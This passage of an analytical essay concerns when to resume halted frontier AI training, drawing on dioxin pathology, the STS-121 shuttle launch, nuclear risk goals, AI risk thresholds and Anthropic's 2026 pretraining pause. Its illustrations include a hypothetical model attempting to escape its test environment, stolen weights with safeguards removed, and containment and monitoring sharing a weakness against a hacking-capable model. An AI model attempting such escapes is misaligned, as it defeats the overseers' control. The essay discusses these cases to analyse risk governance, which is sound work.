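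Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointed out that long before scientists state a conclusion or a probability, they choose methods, classify data and adopt background assumptions, and each choice may be wrong in a way that harms someone. Her evidence came from research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year rat study that regulators came to rely on. Pathologists have read the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and, at the paper industry's request, in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed about how to classify some of the slides and decided by majority vote.

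As with the Red Book's benign tumours, how a pathologist classifies borderline growths can make dioxin look safer or more dangerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so an expert could recognise the high-dose slides. The 1990 reading led Maine to relax its regulation. An official who sees only the final tumour count cannot correct for how the growths were classified. The choice of model has a similar effect. Countries that assumed dioxin has a harmless dose set limits about a hundred times higher than those that assumed it has none.

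Douglas argues that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence to require, but not as evidence. Wanting a chemical to be harmless is no reason to think that it is. Values are also irrelevant when the chance of error is negligible or when an error would hurt nobody outside the research.

A restart panel would soon face the pathologists' problem. Suppose that in six of 400 trials a model tries to leave its test environment and the safeguards stop it each time. The panel could report an attempt rate of 1.5%, or an escape rate of zero, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75%. Both reports are accurate, but an official with a limit of 1% could reach opposite decisions depending on which one she received.

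The obvious remedy is to send her both, which is roughly what Betz (2013) recommends in *In defence of the value free ideal*. Scientists can report a range when the data are ambiguous, and they can run every plausible model and show how the answer changes. They can also attach conditions, such as "if a blocked attempt counts as a failure, the rate is 1.5%". Betz wants them to keep qualifying a finding until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic. He argues that elected institutions should choose a society's goals, and that they lose some of that choice if experts build their own values into the findings.

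Douglas argued in 2009 that stating the uncertainty cannot remove values altogether, because scientists still have to judge whether that statement is accurate enough. Betz replies that a sufficiently cautious statement leaves no significant doubt about its accuracy. For example, a panel can be quite sure it is right when it says "we do not know how likely this is."

Hedging can also be useless. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra was a hedge of the kind Betz recommends, and the company still had to decide what to do. Almost any worrying statement about a new model is true if it begins with "it is possible that". Reporting the result for every combination of disputed choices also soon becomes impractical. Three choices with two options each give eight versions, and ten give 1,024. The Red Book listed dozens of such choices. The panel has to select which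 versions to show, and its selection affects the decision.

Others have sought a middle position. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, holds that practical reasons force science advisers to make value judgments, though she thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's own argument. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, would minimise, but not try to exclude, the influence of outside values when scientists accept or reject claims.

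For a restart panel, something like Stamenkovic's position seems right. Jeffrey's example of the monkey and the child applies much less here, because the panel knows which training run it is advising on and could in principle set a suitable standard of proof. But the panel has no special knowledge of how bad a needless delay would be, and the people who must decide are easy to identify. It can give them a probability and let them decide whether to accept that training is safe to resume, which removes the largest value judgment from its work. Douglas is right that many smaller ones remain. The panel can limit their effect by asking the decision-makers, before the tests begin, how to count blocked attempts and other borderline cases, because once the results are in, everyone can see which way of counting favours which verdict.

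### Proving safety and proving danger

The threshold rule gives an answer for every value of *p*, but sometimes nobody can estimate *p* in a way that others will accept. The decision then depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose a government will allow a restart if the failure rate is below one in 1,000 per trial, and the company has its 400 clean trials. Those trials put an upper limit of one in 133 on the failure rate, which is too high to meet the requirement. But because nobody has seen a failure, a critic cannot show that the rate is above one in 1,000 either. So even though both sides agree about every trial, the halt continues if the company has to show that training is safe, and training resumes if the critic has to show that it is dangerous.

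The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. If critics must prove danger, a company has little reason to look for it, and a weak test that finds nothing works in the company's favour. The dioxin study had only fifty female rats at each dose, and Douglas points out that a group that small could not reveal a chemical that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. If the company must prove safety, weak tests count against it. But no number of trials can prove that a failure is impossible, so demanding proof of safety without saying how much is enough means demanding a permanent halt.

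A burden of proof implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake would be, even if no one states it. Suppose someone would let training resume unless critics are 95% sure that it is unsafe. If the goal is to minimize expected loss, that standard makes sense only if a needless delay is 19 times as bad as the harm from unsafe training. Few people would say so openly. Someone who requires 99.9% confidence in safety is treating the harm as 999 times as bad as the delay, which is easier to defend if the harm is a catastrophe.

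The burden of proof can also shift without anyone deciding that it should. Training usually continues until someone shows a reason to stop it and, once halted, usually stays halted until someone shows a reason to resume. The same inconclusive evidence may therefore be too weak either to start a halt or to end one. In an impatient organisation, the burden can instead shift to those who object to going ahead. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets opposed launching in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that managers had wanted them to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas such reviews normally required proof that it was safe.

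### The launch of STS-121

Twenty years later NASA had another argument about a shuttle launch, this time in public. In 2003 a 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and made a hole in the shuttle's wing. Columbia disintegrated on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticised the silence of safety staff who should have provided a check on the programme's managers. On the first flight after the accident, in July 2005, the shuttle Discovery's tank shed another large piece of foam. NASA removed the part it came from. The main worry for Discovery's next flight, STS-121, was then the ice-frost ramps, the foam that covered 37 metal fittings on the tank.

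The heaviest piece known to have come off these ramps in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that computer models suggested pieces of up to 0.2 pounds might break away and, at the worst time and place, cause catastrophic damage. Engineers had found cracks beneath the foam but could not explain why larger pieces had not already come off. According to Spaceflight Now, the engineers could not prove that pieces above 0.2 pounds were impossible. They had tried a new design, but a large chunk blew off in a wind tunnel, and the old ramps did better.

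NASA put the ramps in its "probable/catastrophic" category, which meant that over a hundred or so flights they would probably cause catastrophic damage. No shuttle had flown with a risk in that category before. At a two-day review that ended on 17 June 2006, the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recorded "no-go". NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quoted a propulsion engineering group that also considered the risk unacceptable. The office responsible for the tank supported the launch on condition that NASA redesigned the ramps as soon as it could. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, approved the launch.

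Griffin explained his reasons the same day, in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He did not believe the "probable" rating. Shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps, and the ramps had caused neither of the two shuttle losses. The models predicted more damage than the flights had shown. A hurried redesign might be worse. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, added that cameras on the flight could show engineers how the foam came off. The shuttles were due to retire in 2010, and Griffin feared that a delay would lead to a dangerous rush to fly the last missions needed to finish the International Space Station.

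The flight record was weaker evidence than Griffin suggested. If "probable" means an even chance of catastrophic damage over a hundred flights, the risk is about 0.7% per flight, and the chance of 114 flights without such damage is about 45%. A clean record would therefore be unsurprising even if the engineers were right. Seven members of the group that had reviewed NASA's return to flight after Columbia had already warned, in remarks reproduced by NASA Watch, that flight history cannot substitute for judgment. Griffin had a stronger argument when he noted that he needed only a few flights before a redesign, since three flights would carry a risk of about 2%.

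Griffin's other main argument was that he was risking the vehicle and the programme but not the crew. The foam could damage the heat shield, but that would matter only on the way home, and the astronauts could inspect the shield in orbit. If they could not repair it, they could wait in the space station, which could support them for about 82 days. NASA expected to be able to launch the shuttle Atlantis to fetch them within 41 to 47 days of deciding to. Griffin admitted that without the station as a refuge he would have had to think harder, and that he would try to shut down the shuttle programme if NASA lost another vehicle.

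Under the rule, the refuge made *L* smaller and so raised the probability of damage that Griffin could accept. Some risk to the crew remained. Harwood pointed out that Atlantis, the rescue shuttle, might suffer the same damage, and O'Connor agreed that there would be no time to change its ramps before a rescue. Containment and monitoring may share a weakness in the same way when a model is very good at hacking.

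O'Connor and Scolese accepted the argument about the crew. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) describes how both men crossed out the words of agreement on the certificate of flight readiness and wrote that they were no-go because the shuttle might be lost. Both added that they would not appeal. In a joint statement NASA (2006) published two days after the review, they said the ramps needed a redesign before the flight but the crew could return safely. A reporter at the briefing complained that his neighbour would never understand how someone could recommend against a launch and still be content for it to go ahead.

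The officials were judging different questions, which helps explain their votes. Scolese and O'Connor were judging whether the vehicle met the technical standard for this flight, and O'Connor thought it was "just barely" in the unacceptable range. Wayne Hale, who managed the shuttle programme, had backed the high rating because he thought the risk was too great for a programme manager to accept alone, though acceptable for the agency. "Unacceptable" in this sense meant that someone more senior had to decide. Griffin was judging whether to fly, given the station, the budget and the schedule as well as the foam. He said the safety office and the chief engineer were not paid to worry about the schedule four years ahead. He told reporters that "advisors advise" and the administrator has to decide.

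Griffin was entitled to take the risk, but he also overruled his engineers on how large it was. He could have accepted their rating and launched anyway, on the grounds that the crew had a refuge and the station had to be finished. By disputing the rating, he made it harder for outsiders to tell whether he would still have launched if he had believed it. Discovery took off on 4 July and landed safely thirteen days later, but a safe landing was about 99% likely even if the engineers' rating was correct.

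## Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Even if NASA's officials had all put the chance of losing Discovery at 0.7%, someone would still have had to judge whether that was an acceptable risk, one that a decision-maker is willing to permit in return for the benefits. That judgment depends on what the flight is worth and whether the risk is fair to the people in danger.

Setting an acceptable level of risk requires judgment even when the public is consulted. A survey can find out how much risk people would tolerate, but someone must choose whom to ask and decide whether a willing majority may endanger an unwilling minority. People also disagree about how to add up harms. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) recounts an example from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, about whether it is worse for one person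 to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. The two are equally bad if only the total number of days matters, but the first is worse if each further day weighs more heavily on the same person.

### Starr's method and Fischhoff's reply

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 article in *Science*, Starr suggested that the acceptable level of risk might be inferred from how people already behave. He assumed that society had reached a rough balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies by trial and error, so accident statistics would show what people accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with an estimate of the benefit in dollars for activities such as driving, hunting, flying and using electricity.

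Starr found that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from imposed ones that bring the same benefit. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr recommended capping the risk from nuclear power at the level of routine living, or about 100 deaths a year per million people.

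Almost nobody outside an AI company chooses to take part in a training run, so Starr's pattern would put frontier training under the stricter standard. But under his cube rule, tolerated risk rises with the cube of the benefit, which Starr noted could be real or imagined. If a developer persuaded people that its model would bring ten times the benefit, they would tolerate a thousand times the risk, which would cancel the stricter standard for risks people don't choose.

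The main objection is that people often put up with risks they do not approve of. A miner may have no other job option, and early smokers did not know what cigarettes did to them. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about thirty activities and technologies, and the members generally thought the existing risks were too high. If they were right, past levels of risk reflect what people failed to prevent as well as what they accepted.

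Fischhoff and four co-authors argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people never accept risks in isolation, only options that combine risks with costs and benefits. A patient may sensibly take a drug that kills one user in a thousand if the disease kills one in ten, then refuse it once a safer drug appears, even though its risk has not changed. Likewise, a 1-in-500 chance of a model escaping might be tolerable if the only alternative were to abandon a valuable model, but not if two more months of work would reduce the chance to 1 in 5,000. They also examined professional judgment, inference from past behaviour and formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis, and concluded that none was value-free or good enough to settle such questions alone.

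Comparing options case by case seems to match how people choose, but it gives a lot of power to whoever lists the options. A company that presents the choice as "train now or let a rival train first" has left out training a smaller model. The approach also gives the neighbours of a dangerous plant no firm limit on their risk, and they may reasonably want one that stays in place however much other people would gain from raising it.

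### How two governments fixed a number

The president appoints, and the Senate confirms, the five members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979, the commission set out to state publicly how safe a nuclear plant should be. It held workshops with engineers, social scientists and others, published draft safety goals for comment in 1982, tried them out for two years and adopted them in 1986.

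One goal concerns sudden deaths from reactor accidents. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of accidental death that Americans generally face. Accidents then killed about five Americans in 10,000 each year, so the goal works out at

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000,

or one in two million a year. A similar goal limits the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about one in 500,000 a year.

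Statisticians supplied the background death rates, but the commissioners chose the 0.1% figure. They thought that at that level, people near a plant would have no special reason for concern. They could have chosen 1% or 0.01% with the same statistics.

To apply the goals to reactors, the commission's staff used a simpler target of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. In 1990 they published a study of five plants and estimated that all five met the 1986 goals. With about a hundred reactors in the country, the simpler target would allow one damaged core per century on average. Whether the country should accept that rate is a question for the commissioners or Congress, however good the engineering and however technical the target looks.

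In Britain, by contrast, the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published the levels of risk it considered tolerable. Sir Frank Layfield, the lawyer who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, had recommended that it do so. The HSE issued proposals in 1988, revised them in 1992 after public comment and extended them to other industries in 2001. It treats an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 as normally intolerable for members of the public who bear it for society's benefit, and the limit for workers is one in 1,000. An annual risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both groups.

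Between these figures, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Parliament put that phrase into the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, but its meaning comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

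Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each faces a one in 100,000 risk of being killed by it each year. That risk is a tenth of the limit, but the operator should still expect one death every ten years. A new filter would halve the risk and so save one life over twenty years. In 2001 the HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million. The operator would have to install the filter if it cost £1.5 million, because that is more than the benefit but not grossly more, and could refuse if it cost £100 million. The rule makes the operator look for better options even when the risk is below the limit, which partly answers Fischhoff.

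The British limit is two hundred times higher than the American goal of one in two million, but the two are not directly comparable. The HSE would normally forbid anything above its limit, whereas the commission regards a plant that meets its goal as safe enough. The HSE's figure of one in a million is closer in purpose to the American goal and only twice as high, although the two figures cover somewhat different causes of death.

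In both countries, appointed officials chose the number under powers that elected representatives had given them. The legislatures didn't vote on it, and the industry didn't decide it, but the officials published drafts that anyone could criticize. Company engineers then calculated whether a plant complied, and government inspectors checked their work.

These figures would not transfer easily to a restart. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's risk would be at the HSE's "broadly acceptable" level, but the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would survive to have descendants. The HSE treats large accidents separately for this reason. It suggested in 2001 that an accident killing fifty or more people at once should be intolerable if its chance is higher than one in 5,000 a year. If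 the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the chance of an accident that kills eight billion people should be below one in 800 billion a year. Nobody designed the rule for such an event, and no test could show that a training run met it.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies have mostly avoided numbers of this sort and use thresholds instead. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines these as points fixed in advance beyond which a developer needs further safeguards. The examples below are invented conditions for a restart.

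| Threshold | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The amount of computation used in training | Outsiders must review any run above 10²⁶ operations |
| Capability | What the model can do, together with adequate safeguards | If the model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, it trains only offline |
| Red line | What the model can do, whatever the safeguards | Training stays halted if the model can copy itself to outside computers |
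| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | The run must have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a thousand people |

Capability thresholds are popular because testers can observe what a model does, whereas estimates of the probability of a catastrophe rest largely on judgment. But the same capabilities can pose very different risks in different circumstances. Suppose a hundred people a year try to use a model for a deadly attack, the safeguards stop 99% of them, and 1% of those who get through succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one per century. If thieves then copy the model's weights and remove the safeguards, the number rises to one a year, although the model is no more capable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) criticises capability thresholds because they often neglect who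 might misuse a model and in what circumstances.

A capability threshold also implies a view about acceptable risk. A company that requires strong security only once a model can help with biological weapons has decided that the risk below that point is tolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note that such thresholds can encode a tolerance for risk without stating it. They think risk thresholds are also hard to set, because estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may vary too widely to show where the line falls. They recommend wide safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds that a range of interested groups have discussed.

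Engineers cannot set the acceptable level of risk alone. One definition of an intolerable risk includes severe harm to public safety and economic loss, which people can at least try to measure, but also "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Whether a change in values is unwelcome depends on whose values take priority.

Ziosi and colleagues identify another way for a company to avoid naming an acceptable level of risk. Many developers assess marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to a baseline. The baseline may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, after ten models the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times, what it was at the start, even though each increase looked small. Aviation regulators use an absolute figure instead. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers,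 sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

### What the experts want

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen technology companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Raman and colleagues report that 27 countries and the European Union also announced they would define thresholds in time for a Paris summit the following February. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues still found it unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate.

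Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD ran the survey in autumn 2024. They invited 379 specialists, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 (43.8%) took part. The participants came from universities, governments, business and civil society in roughly equal numbers, and almost a third worked in the United States. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them.

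Of all 98 statements, respondents disagreed most with the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds, which averaged −1.43. They also disagreed with letting companies set them for now and governments later (−1.03) and, less strongly, with governments setting them alone (−0.42). They generally wanted several groups to set thresholds together. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

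The experts were much less sure what the thresholds should look like. Almost a third (32.2%) neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, the highest share of neutral answers to any statement. One of the most divisive questions was whether a capability threshold should determine if development pauses, and 21.7% took no side. Participants from outside the private sector tended to support deriving capability thresholds from an unacceptable level of risk (0.70), while those in the private sector were on average almost neutral (−0.08).

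The organisers also invited comments from the public through an OECD website. Forty-five people responded. Twelve stressed the need for expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed the need for public consultation. One comment on risk thresholds was that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." People who follow the OECD's website are not a representative sample of the public. The expert survey has a similar limit, since specialists have no special say over who should have the right to set a threshold. Their firm rejection of control by the companies is still significant, given their expertise.

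### The case against the developers, and for them

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, make this complaint most strongly. They write mainly about military AI, and argue that developers and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions about how much danger society should bear, and have justified this by citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks. On their reading of Starr, technologists in a democracy should measure the risk but not decide whether it is acceptable. Starr regarded letting technical experts make that decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

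They contrast this with how Americans set earlier safety limits, which they describe as broad democratic deliberation involving elected representatives, regulators and experts. That description somewhat overstates how democratic the process was. Few citizens ever heard of the 0.1% goal, and appointed commissioners chose it. But the commissioners had to publish their proposal and answer comments on it, and Congress could have overruled them. A company can set its threshold without going through any of this.

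Developers can reply that somebody has to choose a level while governments fail to, and that even a company that never trained another model would have chosen a level of zero. They also know the most about their own models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes a company can influence others by showing that a responsible practice is feasible, which can start a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also cites rivals and the benefits of AI as reasons not to stop altogether.

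Anthropic puts some checks on its own choices through its main safety policy, which is voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Under version 3.0, released in February 2026, the company publishes reports that assess the risk and explain why it is continuing, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve it. These constraints are real, but the people who impose them are part of the company's own governance.

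In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Amodei has to believe competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Even if Amodei is right about how far the risks will fall, he would still need to say who finds the remaining risk acceptable.

Amodei proposes moving this power from companies to the government. Under his proposed law, the government could block a training run that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public" through a defined administrative process. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He expects contested judgment calls and many other problems, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against the benefits of their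 own activities. The proposal gives the decision to a political authority, but somebody in the government would still have to define "unacceptable", as the nuclear commissioners had to define acceptable risk in the 1980s.

### Anthropic's higher standard

Anthropic made such a choice for itself in the autumn of 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he explains that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic now required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The delay halts one stage of one company's frontier training, and starting the run will amount to a decision to restart.

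When OpenAI stopped training in September, it had a known fault to repair. Anthropic has no such fault to repair, so its decision in January depends almost entirely on the standard for acceptable risk, which the company set itself. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had held the largest initial public offering on record eleven days before it announced the delay. Its managers therefore have to satisfy new shareholders as well as follow a safety policy, which is the kind of conflict of interest that worried the experts in the survey.

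Amodei named two things to improve, the next model's alignment and the security that protects its weights from theft. The theft example above shows why that security could matter as much as the model's capabilities. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than a hundred technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

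These are inputs, and the announcement of the delay does not define what result would be good enough. It gives no acceptable level of risk, no test of alignment and no kind of attacker that the security must withstand. It is also unclear whether "higher standard" means a lower acceptable risk or stronger proof that the risk is within the old limit. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, almost five months before the announcement. The planned length of the delay does not provide a standard either. Because research continues during the delay, Lifland estimates that it will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

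Anthropic would also decide whether it had met the standard. According to ABC News, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the pause from a normal gap between training runs, when the company finishes work on models it has already pretrained. Another replied that an insider would probably blow the whistle if the pause were fake. That may be true, but a whistleblower can more easily expose a secret training run than a low standard.

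The best candidate for an outside check is METR, the non-profit that also tested OpenAI's monitoring. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Amodei had conceded in September that in the company's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Outside evaluators are meant to reduce that problem, but Anthropic has kept the January decision for itself and METR has no veto over it.

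Evaluators may also be unable to show the public their evidence. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it shows.

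On the same day, METR released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could dispute the company's reading because Anthropic had committed to a threshold in advance. If Anthropic published its requirements for the next model before the training run began, METR could do the same in January, and people outside the company could argue about whether the requirements are strict enough.

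## Weighing the risk of resuming against the cost of waiting

The last of the five questions, whether resuming is worth more than waiting, has to be answered separately from the others. Anthropic could publish strict requirements, meet them in January and still be wrong to start its training run then if another year of research would make the run much safer. But waiting might achieve very little if the research had stalled or a less careful rival was about to train a similar model.

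### Who gains and who loses

The main benefit of waiting is a lower chance of catastrophe, if someone uses the time to make training safer. Everyone alive shares that benefit, including people who have no say in the decision. Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, though philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone. A delay of a few years would hardly matter to someone born in 2300, unless it allowed some other disaster that AI would have prevented.

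The main loss from waiting is the good that the next models would have done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A two-year delay in a cure would mostly harm the patients who die during those two years, since someone with thirty years to live could still be treated when it arrived.

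Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes some less obvious costs of waiting in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He worries most that an international halt could concentrate power in whoever runs it, or give up ground to authoritarian governments. A halt could also create an "overhang", in which progress builds up and then reaches an unprepared society all at once. He still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold AI back a good deal. In his view, people who accept that humanity might need restraint to survive, but reject it anyway, are in effect planning to die if it proves necessary.

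### Three Mile Island and the harm of being afraid

Someone has to decide which of these gains and losses count before anyone can compare them. For several years, the restart of a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania depended on that decision. On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Unit 1, next to it, was undamaged and had already shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep Unit 1 closed until the commission could determine whether it was safe to run.

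A local residents' association, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), argued that even without another accident, the restart would cause severe psychological damage to people living near the reactor and weaken the surrounding communities. The commission had invited views on whether it should consider such harm, but then decided not to take evidence on it.

PANE sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major actions, and won on appeal in 1982. In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, two of the three judges held that the commission had to study whether the effects on psychological health were significant. The third objected in a separate opinion that no court had ever held that psychological stress counted under the act.

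The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that an effect counts under the act only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. The commission had assessed Unit 1's low-level radiation, its discharge of warm water into the river and the extra fog from its cooling towers. It had also assessed the risk of an accident and concluded that this had not changed significantly since 1972. But Rehnquist considered the causal chain leading to the residents' distress too long, because the distress would come from their perception of a risk.

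The court did not deny that fear can make people ill, but it doubted that agencies could distinguish such illness from the distress of people who simply opposed the policy. It also thought that trying to do so would divert resources from protecting the physical environment. Rehnquist wrote that whether a technology's gains are worth its risks might be an important question, but that it should be argued in the political process.

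Psychologists could have surveyed the residents and might have found more harm than the fog would cause. Their findings would not have changed the outcome, because the court had ruled that psychological harm was outside the scope of the assessment.

The residents had already tried the political process. In a non-binding referendum in May 1982, voters in three nearby counties rejected the restart by about two to one. On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted 4–1 to allow it, with James Asselstine dissenting. Unit 1 restarted that October, after six and a half years, and ran until 2019. The harm PANE described did not depend on another accident, so the unit's long record does not show that PANE was wrong.

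Before weighing whether to resume AI training, a panel would also have to decide which effects to count, such as whether to include public fear after a widely reported escape or the jobs that a more capable model would eliminate. The total will look just as precise even if the panel leaves something out.

### A model of when to resume

The threshold *D* / (*D* + *L*) compares resuming with holding back at a single moment. A simple model can add time. Suppose that a halt is in force and safety research continues. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if training resumed today. Suppose research reduces that chance by the same proportion every year, so that after *t* years it is *p*e^(−*kt*). The constant *k* measures how fast the research works. If *k* is 0.5, the risk falls by about 39% a year. *L* is again the loss from a catastrophe, and *c* is the loss from each year of waiting, in the same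 units. The expected cost of resuming after *t* years is then

*ct* + *pL*e^(−*kt*).

Waiting a little longer costs *c* per year and saves *kpL*e^(−*kt*) per year. If the saving is larger at first, it shrinks as the risk falls, and the total cost is lowest when the two are equal:

*c* = *kpL*e^(−*kt*), which gives *t* = ln(*kpL*/*c*) / *k*.

If *kpL* is smaller than *c*, even the first month of waiting costs more than it saves, and training should resume at once. The table shows the results for some invented figures.

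| Case | *p* | *k* | *L* | *c* | Best wait | Risk left at restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 3.2 years | 1% |
| Delay is twice as costly | 5% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 years | 2% |
| Catastrophe is ten times worse | 5% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 5 | 7.8 years | 0.1% |
| Initial risk is twice as high | 10% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 4.6 years | 1% |
| Research is very slow | 5% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 5 | None | 5% |

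The people in the first three cases agree on how dangerous training is and how fast research makes it safer, but their best dates for resuming are up to six years apart. Some of that disagreement could be factual, since *c* depends on what the next models would achieve. The rest is about how much those achievements matter compared with a catastrophe.

Counting lives gives rough estimates of *c* and *L*. About 60 million people die each year. If safe frontier AI would prevent one death in ten, *c* is 6 million lives per year of waiting. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, *L* is about 8 billion lives. With *p* at 5% and *k* at 0.5, the best wait is then seven years. If AI would instead prevent 50 million deaths a year, the best wait is 2.8 years. Both figures ignore future generations. If including them makes extinction ten times worse, the best wait is 4.6 years longer in each case.

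The risk left at the best restart date is *c*/(*kL*), which does not depend on *p*. Two officials who disagree about the initial risk, such as those with 5% and 10% in the table, would therefore choose different dates but resume at the same remaining risk. That remaining risk is lower when research is fast, because each extra year of waiting then reduces the risk more. This fits Fischhoff's argument that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives.

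In the last row of the table, the best option under the model is to resume immediately, even though research does almost nothing to reduce the danger. This counterintuitive result follows from the assumption that training will resume eventually, so waiting for slow research only adds to the total loss. Under the model, the loss from a permanent halt would be infinite. Someone who might give up frontier AI altogether therefore has to put a finite value on it. If all its future benefits together are worth 40, never resuming means a loss of 40, which is less than the expected loss of 50 from resuming at once.

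### When others keep training

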